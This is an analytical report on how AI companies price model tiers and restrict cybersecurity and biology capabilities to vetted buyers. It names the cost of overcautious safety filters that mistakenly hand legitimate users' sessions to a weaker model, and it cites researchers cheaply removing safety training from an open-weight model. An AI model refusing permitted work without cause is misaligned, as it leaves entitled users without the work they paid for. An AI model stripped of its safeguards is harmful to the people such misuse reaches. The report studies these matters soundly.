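A version's income can hold up even as its share of spending falls. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, and among the 28 frontier versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median earned only 8% less than at the start. OpenRouter has grown faster than the AI companies themselves, so the drop in income would be larger elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues estimate a drop of 67 to 78% when they use the largest developers' growth instead.

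This also helps explain why studies seem to disagree about who takes an older model's customers. Zhang and colleagues attribute four-fifths of the lost share to newer models from other companies, and between a tenth and a third to the same company's newer models, depending on how closely those substitute for each other. Fradkin, by contrast, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once and other companies' models showed no obvious change. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a June 2026 workshop, likewise reports that a new model rarely draws its users from other developers. But Fradkin counted tokens in the weeks around a launch, while Zhang and colleagues measured shares of a fast-growing market over a year. Both can be right if most customers stay with their company when it updates its model, while new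 customers and new projects go to whichever company is ahead.

The figure of four-fifths is less certain than the speed of the decline. Rival releases come so often that Zhang and colleagues had few months without one for comparison, and in those months shares fell almost as fast as after a release. So they had to infer the cause of the decline from which models gained share.

### How fast prices fall in each tier

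Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 by hand, sorted them into three tiers, and fitted a constant annual percentage decline to each tier. Prices halved about every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. The fitted halving time for flagships was 3.59 years, but time explained only 3% of the variation in their prices, so there was effectively no trend.

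Time explained only 19% of the variation for economy models and 31% for mid-range ones, so the half-lives for those tiers are also rough. Du also defines the tiers by price, which is a bigger problem. A flagship costs more than $5 per million input tokens, and an economy model costs less than $0.50. If a company cuts its best model from $8 to $4.90, the model stops being a flagship and the cut disappears from the flagship data. Du's own illustration of a mid-range decline starts with GPT-4 at $30 and GPT-4 Turbo at $10, both of which were flagships by this definition. The finding that top prices have no trend therefore results partly from how Du defines a flagship.

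Zhang and colleagues found that the price of models with the same ability, speed and other characteristics fell 71% a year, halving in under seven months. Versions already on sale did not get cheaper. Weighted by use, their prices rose about 11% a year because introductory offers on two popular models ended. Customers therefore get the same ability for less only by moving to a newer model.

All these figures are prices per token, and jobs now use many more tokens than before. *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) gives the example of a task whose unit price falls from $1 to 10 cents while the units used rise from one to 50, raising the bill from $1 to $5. An AI agent that plans, uses tools and checks its work resends everything it has read so far at each step. The research firm Gartner estimates that such work uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary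 chat. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers started using a coding agent.

A higher-priced model can also finish a job for less money, an argument Anthropic made when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.2, for example, sometimes finishes a job for less than Opus 5.5.

### What an open rival does to the menu

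The menu of token budgets in the previous section applies to a market with a single seller. Bergemann and colleagues also model competition between that seller, the leader, and an open-weight model that many hosts, the "competitive fringe", offer at cost. Customers can use both models but must give each task to only one. The open model is cheaper for small amounts of work, but the leader's model gains the advantage as the amount grows because it benefits more from fine-tuning.

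Customers then fall into three groups. Those with little valuable work use only the open model. Those in the middle buy only from the leader, which sells them just enough computing that adding open-model use would not be worth the money. Those at the top get the same amount of computing as they would from a monopolist.

The square-root example from the previous section shows why the middle group needs special treatment. The leader still pays 1 per unit of computing, but anyone can now buy open-model computing that does the same work for 1.25.

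| Customer's index | Budget and price from a monopolist | Budget and price with an open rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 for 4.50 | 4 for 5.00 |
| 6 | 4 for 10.00 | 5.76 for 7.20 |
| 7 | 9 for 16.50 | 9 for 11.17 |
| 8 | 16 for 24.00 | 16 for 18.67 |

Keeping the small budgets small no longer works when a customer with a budget of 1 can buy three more units of the open model at 1.25 each. The leader earns 1 instead of nothing by selling that customer all four units at the open model's price. The customer at 6 is also in the middle group. The customers at 7 and 8 get the same budgets as before but pay less, because the leader has to match or beat the open model's deal.

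With these simple costs, the leader could undercut the open model even for the smallest customers. In the full model, the lowest group exists because small amounts of work are cheaper to run on the open model, so the leader would lose money by matching the open model's price.

The prediction broadly fits usage on OpenRouter, where simple work such as translation goes to cheap models. Its weak point is the assumption that customers care only about quality and price. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same test scores, yet handled only a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Customers may distrust open models, want technical support, or have found weaknesses that the tests don't measure. Hosts of the same open model also charged widely different prices, so some must have been charging well above cost.

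### How far behind the open models are

According to Watkins, by mid-2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years, the smallest gap yet measured. He doesn't give a number of months, but he says AI becomes a commodity if open models stay within 12 months and the newest closed models are only slightly better for practical work. If the gap holds at 18 months or more, he says, access to the best models becomes a lasting business advantage.

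How much the lag before open models catch up matters to a seller depends on how long a model brings in revenue. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, a frontier version loses most of its revenue share within six months of release. An open model that takes six months to catch up therefore does limited damage to the version it copies. It does more damage to the lower tiers, where a company sells last year's capability at a reduced price and an open model now offers the same capability for less. The seller can keep a high top price only if it has a newer model to sell at that price.

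### Anthropic's top price since April 2026

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to approved customers in April 2026 at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June, it put Fable 5 on general sale at $10 and $50, Quartz (2026) reported. Axios noted that this was double the price of Anthropic's Opus models, so Mythos Preview had cost five times as much as Opus. Fable 5 also had stronger safeguards and was available to a much larger group of buyers, so it is hard to say how much of the 60% drop was a price cut and how much reflected those differences.

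Fable 5.1 kept the $10 and $50 prices, but Anthropic cut the price of reusing already processed text by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The Free Press Journal gave the new rate as $0.25 per million tokens, which implies an old rate of $1.00, and reported savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% for agents. Anthropic lowered all three prices with Fable 5.2 in November.

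The last column of the table shows what this means for an agent that reads 500,000 tokens of new text, rereads 10 million tokens and writes 100,000, excluding any charge for storing the text.

| Model | New input / output, per million | Reused text, per million | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $1.00 | $20.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $0.25 | $12.50 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.20 | $10.00 |

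The list price fell by 20% in five months, while the cost of this job fell by half, so list prices alone would not show most of the change.

Some of the pressure on Fable came from Anthropic's own cheaper models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, says that Opus 5 addressed many of the complaints about Fable 5, including its price and its absence from most subscription plans, although Fable still made fewer factual errors. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on every score but one, at 40% of the price. For a time, then, customers who paid for the top tier were getting a model that did worse on most of Anthropic's own tests.

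OpenAI added to the pressure in September with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0 to Fable 5.1's 32.4% but did worse at operating a computer and on a broad test of expert knowledge. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on every test that both models took. OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same list price as Fable 5.2, so neither company now charges more than the other for its best generally available model.

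## What changes when buyers must be approved?

Anyone can buy Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic and OpenAI withhold some of the models' cybersecurity abilities from ordinary customers. Anthropic also withholds much of its model's biology ability. Customers who want these abilities have to apply for them, and OpenAI tells applicants that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

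### How Fable hands over a request

Fable's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests in restricted areas. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it defended handing requests over to Opus by arguing that a weaker answer is better than a refusal, and it promised to notify the user each time.

Anthropic explains on a help page that the classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so a customer can trigger them without typing anything sensitive. The conversation then moves to Opus and stays there until the customer switches back. Anthropic warns that Fable may switch to Opus again if the original request is still in the conversation.

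Since September, Fable has been able to look for software vulnerabilities. It still passes on requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) or run penetration tests, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. In biology, it will interpret lab results and explain symptoms, but requests for research in virology, toxicology or molecular design go to Opus.

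A filter that checks only the request will make mistakes in these fields, because harmless and harmful work can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Knowing who is asking can help, so both companies check customers.

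### What applicants have to show

Anthropic has one approval program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Each loosens safeguards only in its own field. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels, each covering Mythos and the newer Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Who may apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real | No default limit | Two days |
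| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, now running longer |
| Specialized | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Defense applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm basic account security. Red Team applicants also confirm that they run background checks and that staff use devices the organization controls, and they must show evidence of skill. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without either needs a year of business registration, at least two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

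The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for turning organizations down. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the applicant to share its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

The Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards for professional research. In September it was invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), and Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government.

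In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quoted OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

By May the program had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed the difference with two requests. Asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help to an ordinary customer, but wrote the exploit for an approved one. Asked to run the exploit on a live server, GPT-5.5 declined even for the approved customer, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, ran it. OpenAI said it had trained the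 cyber model mainly to be more permissive, with little added skill.

Under Daybreak, the successor, individuals can apply for Blue, but only organizations can apply for Red. OpenAI asks about the applicant's security work and weighs how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra needs Red for looser safeguards, and the specialist model GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. A Blue customer therefore chooses between OpenAI's best model with ordinary safeguards and a weaker model with looser ones.

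### What comes with approval

Approved customers give up some privacy. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. This is a problem for a bank or hospital that has promised its clients not to store their information elsewhere. In April, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded any organization with a zero-retention agreement. Organizations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now join without retention, and Anthropic is preparing a system that keeps the records in a cloud account the customer controls. OpenAI treats retention separately from approval.

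Both companies also restrict use to the customer's own security work. Anthropic makes approved firms apply again for each service they want to sell to clients, and OpenAI has a separate partner program for such firms. Anthropic counts every administrator toward its user limit, and an organization that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. Approved users can still run into filters, because both companies keep some safeguards at every level.

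### Why a higher price would not do the same job

The people who would pay most for Mythos, a model that writes exploits, include criminals who expect to profit from the exploits. Charging a higher price would be simpler than checking certificates, but it wouldn't keep these criminals out.

Suppose 1,000 legitimate buyers value looser safeguards at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a month, and ten attackers would each pay up to $500. At a price of $20, 800 legitimate buyers and all ten attackers buy, so attackers are 1.2% of customers. At $90, only 100 legitimate buyers remain, and attackers are 9%. Raising the price drives away legitimate buyers before it drives away any attackers. Only a price above $500 would keep the attackers out, and no legitimate buyer would pay that much.

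Anthropic sells Mythos only to buyers it approves, and charges them the ordinary price. Suppose a penetration-testing team values a day's work from Mythos at $300, and the same work from Fable, with frequent handovers to Opus, at $120. Either costs $50. If Anthropic approves the team, the team gains $250 a day. If not, it gains $70 and can't get Mythos by offering more, though it would pay up to $180 extra.

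In the versioning examples, large firms kept a gain because the seller couldn't tell them from small ones. When buyers must be approved, the seller knows who its best-placed customers are because it has read their registration papers and test reports. It could use that information to charge them more, but Anthropic mostly doesn't. Subscribers don't get a smaller allowance either, because Mythos and Fable share the same weekly limit on the Max and Ultra plans.

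Turning away a legitimate team is also more wasteful than turning away a buyer of a scarce good. If a theater refuses to sell someone a ticket, another person gets the seat. Refusing Mythos to a team frees only the computing the team would have used and paid for. The $180 of extra value is lost unless the refusal prevents some harm.

Applying also takes effort, which, unlike money paid to a seller, no one receives. A researcher with a public record needs little effort. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. The newsletter suggests the approval depended on published findings and talks tied to a specific organization. A capable newcomer with no publications would find it harder to prove the same skill.

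Companies that can't get approval to use a model may still be able to buy work done with it. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, an approved firm's staff can use the model on a client's systems and give the client a finished report, as long as the client never sees the raw output. The firm might charge the client much more than the tokens cost and keep the difference.

### What the seller gets in return

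The main benefit of vetting buyers is lower expected harm. Suppose a customer brings in $50,000 of profit a year, and a serious attack through its account would cost the seller $1 billion in damages and lost business. If the chance of such an attack is one in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, and the seller should refuse the customer. If vetting reduces the chance to one in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $10,000, and the customer is worth $40,000 a year. Since the seller would otherwise refuse the customer, vetting is worthwhile if it costs less than $40,000 a year.

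These figures are invented, and real sellers can't know the probabilities this precisely. But the calculation shows why a seller might pay for vetting without charging buyers for it. The seller also bears only part of the harm. If an attack did $20 billion of damage but cost the seller only $1 billion, the seller would have too little reason to be careful, which is one argument for government involvement.

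Anthropic has a direct interest in staying on good terms with the US government. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives have forced it to pull its Fable and Mythos models before. Anthropic would lose far more revenue by withdrawing a flagship model for even a few weeks than it could gain by charging a few hundred security firms a higher price. Reviewing applicants jointly with officials probably makes another withdrawal less likely, although neither side has said so.

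Sellers also learn from approved customers. OpenAI presented the limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber partly as a way to learn from partners where its safeguards needed tightening. Anthropic uses the data it retains to find false alarms as well as attacks.

Approval can also lead to later sales. An approved firm builds its methods around the model and trains its staff on it, which gives it a reason to stay. Some firms advertise their approval. Cycode, a security company, announced that it had joined Anthropic's program, and SecurityBrief quoted an executive at another vendor who said verified access gave customers a more accurate picture of their risks. Such announcements promote Anthropic too. The value of these effects is hard to estimate from outside because neither company publishes revenue by approved customer.

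### What mistaken refusals cost

A mistaken handover to Opus lowers the quality of the product a legitimate buyer has paid for. Anthropic said at the June launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no handover, and admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal.

We can't infer much about any particular customer from that average. If the affected 5% of sessions were spread evenly, someone with 20 sessions a month would lose one. If they all belonged to a tenth of customers, those customers would lose half of their sessions. The second case is probably more realistic, because the filters work by subject, and a person who asks about biology today will probably ask about it again tomorrow.

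A medical writer might value a session with Fable at $10 and one with Opus at $6. If half of her Fable sessions are handed over to Opus, her average session is worth $8. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related handovers. If her rate fell by that much, 7.5% of her sessions would go to Opus and the average would be worth $9.70. A drug chemist whose sessions all go to Opus gets $6 before and after the change, so he would do better to buy Opus directly, which costs less.

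When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it repeated the 85% figure but described it more narrowly. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the classifiers fire 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements compare the new filters with June's, so Fable 5.1 did not bring a second cut of the same size. Anthropic hasn't said how often the filters originally fired on such questions, so the number of patients and students who still get Opus by mistake is unknown.

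Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity filter intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of the drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable to search for vulnerabilities. The 60% figure doesn't separate the effect of that change from any improvement in the filter's ability to recognize harmless work.

Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a better measure, since the safeguards are the only difference between them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The test involved no attacks, so users lost those five points for no benefit. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the safeguards removed more than half of the lead Fable 5.1 would otherwise have had over it.

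A scientific study may also begin on one model and continue on another. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, advises researchers to record the exact model and every switch between models so that others can repeat their work.

### Protection or advantage?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they restrict these abilities to prevent misuse, and there is good evidence of danger. Axios reported in June that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. In an Anthropic test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did, without explicit training for the task. Gene therapy requires that skill, which might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

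The other view is that approval lets a company keep its best abilities for itself and favored partners, which is easiest to argue in biology. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that Anthropic's biology work had moved beyond computer tests. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that the company was investigating candidates for nine of 14 targets. At the time, Fable was sending most biology questions from paying customers to Opus 4.8. Whatever Anthropic intended, its drug researchers had a better tool than most of their competitors could buy.

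Some of the other restrictions also cover work close to Anthropic's own business. Fable's filters cover a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI, including the design of AI chips and of systems for training large models. They also target distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic defends the restriction on distillation as a safety measure, because someone could release the copied abilities without safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but a company that cared only about market share would impose the same restriction.

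Equal prices count somewhat against the commercial view. If Anthropic wanted to profit directly from scarcity, it would charge approved firms more, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI's higher price for Daybreak Red is more ambiguous because it applies to a different model. Even with equal prices, Anthropic could benefit indirectly, such as by getting a head start in drug discovery or security products. Its own code-scanning tool, Claude Security, runs on Mythos, while outside firms can't yet get approval for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products that keep the model's raw output from customers, so the rule may be about how much control customers have.

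Anthropic loosened the biology filters in August, a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and attributed the change to a more precise classifier. The timing is also some evidence against a mainly commercial motive, since a company protecting its lead would have little reason to loosen the filters before a rival caught up. However, the change mostly helped patients, students and doctors, who don't compete with a drug program, and the filters still applied to professional researchers, who might.

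Data on approvals would be better evidence. Anthropic could publish how often it approves drug companies, universities and AI developers that meet the same security standards. If it turned down direct competitors more often than equally secure applicants from other fields, that would be hard to explain as a precaution against misuse. Anthropic could also say whether its own drug researchers work under the same monitoring and limits as outside laboratories. The restrictions on AI development still lack a test like the one on virus shells, which would show what harm someone could do with Fable's help in designing a chip.

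The evidence so far suggests that the cybersecurity tiers exist mainly for protection, since the danger is well documented and the two companies have approved many firms that sell their own security services. The danger in biology is also real, but Anthropic has more to gain commercially from keeping others out, so its decisions there deserve closer outside checking.

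## Who gains and who loses from tiers?

In the earlier example of 100 large firms and 200 small ones, adding a weak model brought in the small firms, which had bought nothing before, and cut the strong model's price from 100 to 85. No customer was worse off, and the total benefit, meaning what the models are worth to the firms that use them, rose from 10,000 to 15,000.

The result changes if there are 300 small firms. A company with only the strong model would then earn more by selling it to everyone at 30 than by charging 100, so the small firms would have had the strong model even without tiers.

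| | 200 small firms, strong model only | 200 small firms, both models | 300 small firms, strong model only | 300 small firms, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 85 and 25 | 30 | 85 and 25 |
| Seller's revenue | 10,000 | 13,500 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Gain to large firms | 0 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| Gain to small firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total benefit | 10,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 | 17,500 |

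With 300 small firms, tiers cost the large firms 5,500 and earn the company an extra 4,000. The other 1,500 is lost because each small firm uses a model worth 5 less to it. The small firms break even, because the company charges them the full value of whichever model they get.

Whether tiers help therefore depends on what the seller would do without them. In this example, the answer changes at 234 small firms, where a single price of 30 first earns more than a price of 100. Between 234 and 1,099 small firms, tiers raise revenue but lower total benefit. Above 1,100, the company would earn more by dropping the weak model and selling the strong one to everyone.

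Serving costs can reverse the result again. Suppose, as before, that the strong model costs 20 to serve and the weak one costs 5. With 300 small firms, a company selling only one model could earn at most 8,000 after costs, either by selling the strong model to large firms at 100 or the weak one to everyone at 25. Selling both earns 12,500 and leaves no customer worse off. The weak model is the right one for small firms because they value the strong model at only 5 more, and it costs 15 more to serve.

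### One product at two prices

Charging different groups different prices for the same product, a kind of price discrimination, cannot raise total benefit unless total sales rise. Cowan (2007), in *The welfare effects of third-degree price discrimination with non-linear demand functions*, credits this result to Hal Varian in 1985, building on Richard Schmalensee's 1981 work.

When a seller replaces a single price with a higher price for one group and a lower price for another, the buyers who drop out all valued the product at more than the old price, while those who join all valued it at less. If no more people join than leave, the product has moved from people who value it more to people who value it less.

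Suppose a company sells a subscription that costs nothing to serve. At a price of p, it has 100 − p subscribers in a rich country and 60 − p in a poorer one. If it must charge one price, it earns the most at 40, with 60 subscribers in the rich country and 20 in the poorer one. If it can set separate prices, it charges 50 and 30 and gets 50 subscribers and 30. The total is 80 either way, but separate prices lose ten subscribers in the rich country who valued the product at about 45 and add ten in the poorer country who value it at about 35. Revenue rises from 3,200 to 3,400 and total benefit falls from 5,200 to 5,100. A government might still prefer separate prices, since total benefit counts a dollar the same whether a richer or a poorer person gains it.

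If instead only 40 − p people in the poorer country would subscribe at price p, the company's best single price is 50, and nobody there subscribes. A separate price of 20 there brings in 20 people and harms no one. Cowan sets this case aside because separate pricing opens a new market. He found that when both groups would buy at a single price, price discrimination lowers total benefit for nearly all the demand curves economists commonly use.

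Charging different prices for the same product, as with regional prices and professional discounts, can raise total benefit only if total sales rise. This rule doesn't carry over directly to versions of different quality, because a seller can raise total benefit with the same number of customers by moving some of them to a model that is much cheaper to run.

### When customers compete with each other

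So far, each customer's benefit has come at nobody else's expense. That is often false when customers use AI against one another.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four versions of this market that ran in parallel. In two of them, the company randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, while the median price was $12.

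The people with Haiku didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

Two extra deals presumably left both sides better off, but the better prices are a transfer, since each extra dollar for a seller comes from a buyer. Both sides therefore have a reason to pay for the stronger agent. If both do, much of the advantage cancels out and the AI company keeps what they paid. This was a small pilot among coworkers who volunteered, so the effects may differ in size when companies bargain over real contracts. It still raises a problem for the theory of versioning, in which buyers choose a tier by comparing what each is worth to them, because people who can't tell that a weak agent got them a bad price won't know they should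 upgrade.

The evidence suggests a smaller gap between tiers in most office work than in negotiation. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models, and paid them for finished work. Having any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes on a typical 25-minute task. If a cheap tier is roughly a year behind the best one, a small firm that buys it keeps most of the gain from using AI.

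On writing and analysis tasks, people with AI help produced work that scored about 4.3 out of 7 for quality, whichever model they used. The strongest models' answers averaged above 6 when graded without human edits. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.

This should help firms on cheap tiers only when a person rewrites the model's output. Merali's participants worked through a chat window with almost no tools, on tasks that took under an hour. A firm that hands a whole job to an agent gets the model's unedited output, whose quality rose by about half a grade for a tenfold increase in training compute. The tier a firm can afford should matter more as firms delegate more. Similarly, *Artificial Effort* (2026), which tested models on tasks that economists use to measure human effort, reports that performance depended mainly on a model's tier and much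 less on which company made it.

In tutoring, average quality can hide the gap between tiers. *FairTutor* (2026) found that a low-cost model's answers to students were within half a point of a premium model's on 78% of questions. Sending only the hard questions to the premium model raised average quality but cut that share to 72%, mostly because the cheaper model gave weaker answers to easy and medium questions. A school that upgrades only for difficult problems may leave some of its students further behind.

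### Besanson's model of exclusion

A firm that a seller refuses to approve cannot upgrade by paying more, as a firm on a cheap tier can, and its competitors may have the better model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper from April, models an AI company that sells software firms access to its models and also sells its own application. Anthropic is in this position with Claude Code, which competes with programming tools that run on Anthropic's API.

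If the company gives its rivals slower or less reliable service, some of their users switch to its own application, but some rivals leave and stop paying fees. The company will give rivals worse service when the users it wins are worth more than the fees it loses. This does further harm because rivals with fewer users have less reason to improve their products.

Besanson describes restricted models with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in ability between the best model and the one on general sale, divided by the ability of the best model. If the best model scores 80 on a test and the one on general sale scores 60, τ is 0.25. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who cannot get the best model. The company's gain from shutting out rivals rises with either number, as long as the other is above zero.

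He expects this advantage to last longer than one from ordinary discrimination in service, such as faster response times, which competitors can match. In his account, competitors cannot eliminate it by improving the models on general sale, so it lasts until the company chooses to release the restricted model.

That conclusion depends heavily on his market having only one AI company. In reality, OpenAI had a restricted cybersecurity model within a month of Anthropic's. But a second seller helps an excluded firm only if that seller has different approval rules, and a firm too small to satisfy either company gets neither model.

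Besanson's proof also leaves out the income the company gives up by refusing to sell the better model, though it counts the users who move to the company's application when their supplier is excluded. His analysis of slow service does include lost fees. If the proof included them too, excluding more customers would sometimes lower profit.

### Which of Besanson's figures are assumed

Besanson calls his calibration illustrative and labels the source of each input. He set several inputs by judgment: how much an application's quality depends on the model, how hard it is to change supplier, how readily rivals leave, and what better service costs to provide. His τ for cybersecurity, between 0.25 and 0.40, comes from test results that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview.

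He lists κ as observed, but his value of 0.95 is not a measurement. He bases it on about 12 partners, yet he also reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so by his own definition κ should be above 0.999. Using that value would barely change his result, because τ × κ would then be almost equal to τ.

His figures for discrimination in service are less reliable. He estimates that Google would give its own products service 0.27 better than it would give its rivals', on a scale from 0 to 1. He says readers can reproduce such estimates with his formula, but his inputs for Google give a gap of at most about 0.05, whatever the market share of Google's application.

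He also estimates that discrimination costs $66 billion a year, with a range of $35 billion to $95 billion. To get that total, he assumes a loss of $8 to $25 per user. For restricted cybersecurity models alone, his central estimate is zero, plus or minus $5 billion.

### The duties he proposes

Besanson proposes that regulators impose duties on a company if its customers depend heavily on its models, compete with it, and would find it hard to leave, and if there is evidence that it discriminates. Such evidence would include a τ × κ above 0.2 without adequate transparency. The company would then have to serve outside developers about as well as its own products, keep records of how its assistants choose between its own tools and other firms', and offer similar customers similar terms.

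A company that restricts access to a model has three further duties. It must publish its reason beforehand, give access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need (including competitors), and publish and regularly review the conditions for wider release. Regulators would presume that a safety restriction is legitimate if the company met all three duties.

Besanson judged that Anthropic met these conditions in April because it had explained its purpose, included Google and Microsoft among its partners, and committed to a broad release once it had good enough safeguards. But his proposal requires admitting everyone with a comparable need, which is a much harder test than admitting two large competitors.

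### When exclusion is worth its cost

Keeping a dangerous ability from most customers can raise total benefit even if the few who get it grow rich. Besanson accepts this and extends his model with a term for prevented harm. Suppose general release of a model would be worth $500 million a year to the excluded customers and would cause $2 billion of expected damage. A restriction that prevents 40% of the damage saves $800 million, which outweighs the customers' loss, but one that prevents only 10% saves $200 million, which does not. Profits that the admitted firms take from their rivals don't change either result, because they are transfers between firms.

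Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the more capable and dangerous a system is, the narrower access to it should be. They want public bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than sellers, to set the tiers. Their strongest evidence is about open-weight models. Researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This evidence is a weaker reason to refuse a customer who uses a model through an API, since the seller can monitor that customer and cut off access.

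The effect of restriction also depends on what the seller would otherwise do. In April, Anthropic thought the safeguards for a general release of Mythos Preview didn't exist yet, so the alternative to a vetted release was probably no release. Compared with no release, the firms it turned away fell behind the firms it admitted, but they wouldn't have had the model either way.

The restriction also has to protect people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the costs and benefits of withholding AI, warns that without good records, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or never protected anyone.

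Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a Mozilla post reporting that scans with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The model may not explain the whole twelvefold difference, because the scans covered different versions of the browser and Mozilla may have put more effort into the later one. But everyone who updated Firefox got the fixes, including people whom Anthropic would never have approved to use Mythos Preview.

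### Who got access first

Mozilla got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving Mythos Preview to selected organizations. The roughly 50 initial partners were technology companies, financial institutions and US government agencies, according to Business Today (2026).

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations on June 2, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organizations. IT Voice's *Anthropic Extands Highly Guarded Claude Mythos AI Access to India* reported that the program then also included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, so some public bodies outside the United States seem to have waited about two months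 for access.

The selection rule makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people with the fewest approvals, but it does little for an organization that runs software nobody else uses. A regional hospital with its own scheduling system gains from a safer browser, but no large vendor will scan that system. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need such tools. It had given access to about 200, at most one in a thousand of them.

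Access alone wouldn't have solved the problem for many of the rest. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. An organization with no security staff would have had no one to work through a long list of flaws.

Small firms often rely on suppliers instead. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reported that community banks depend on outside vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards to address the added risk. If a vendor gets a restricted model and repairs its banking software, all its client banks benefit. If it doesn't, the banks have little influence over that. A small bank can now also apply directly for the Defense level of Anthropic's cybersecurity program.

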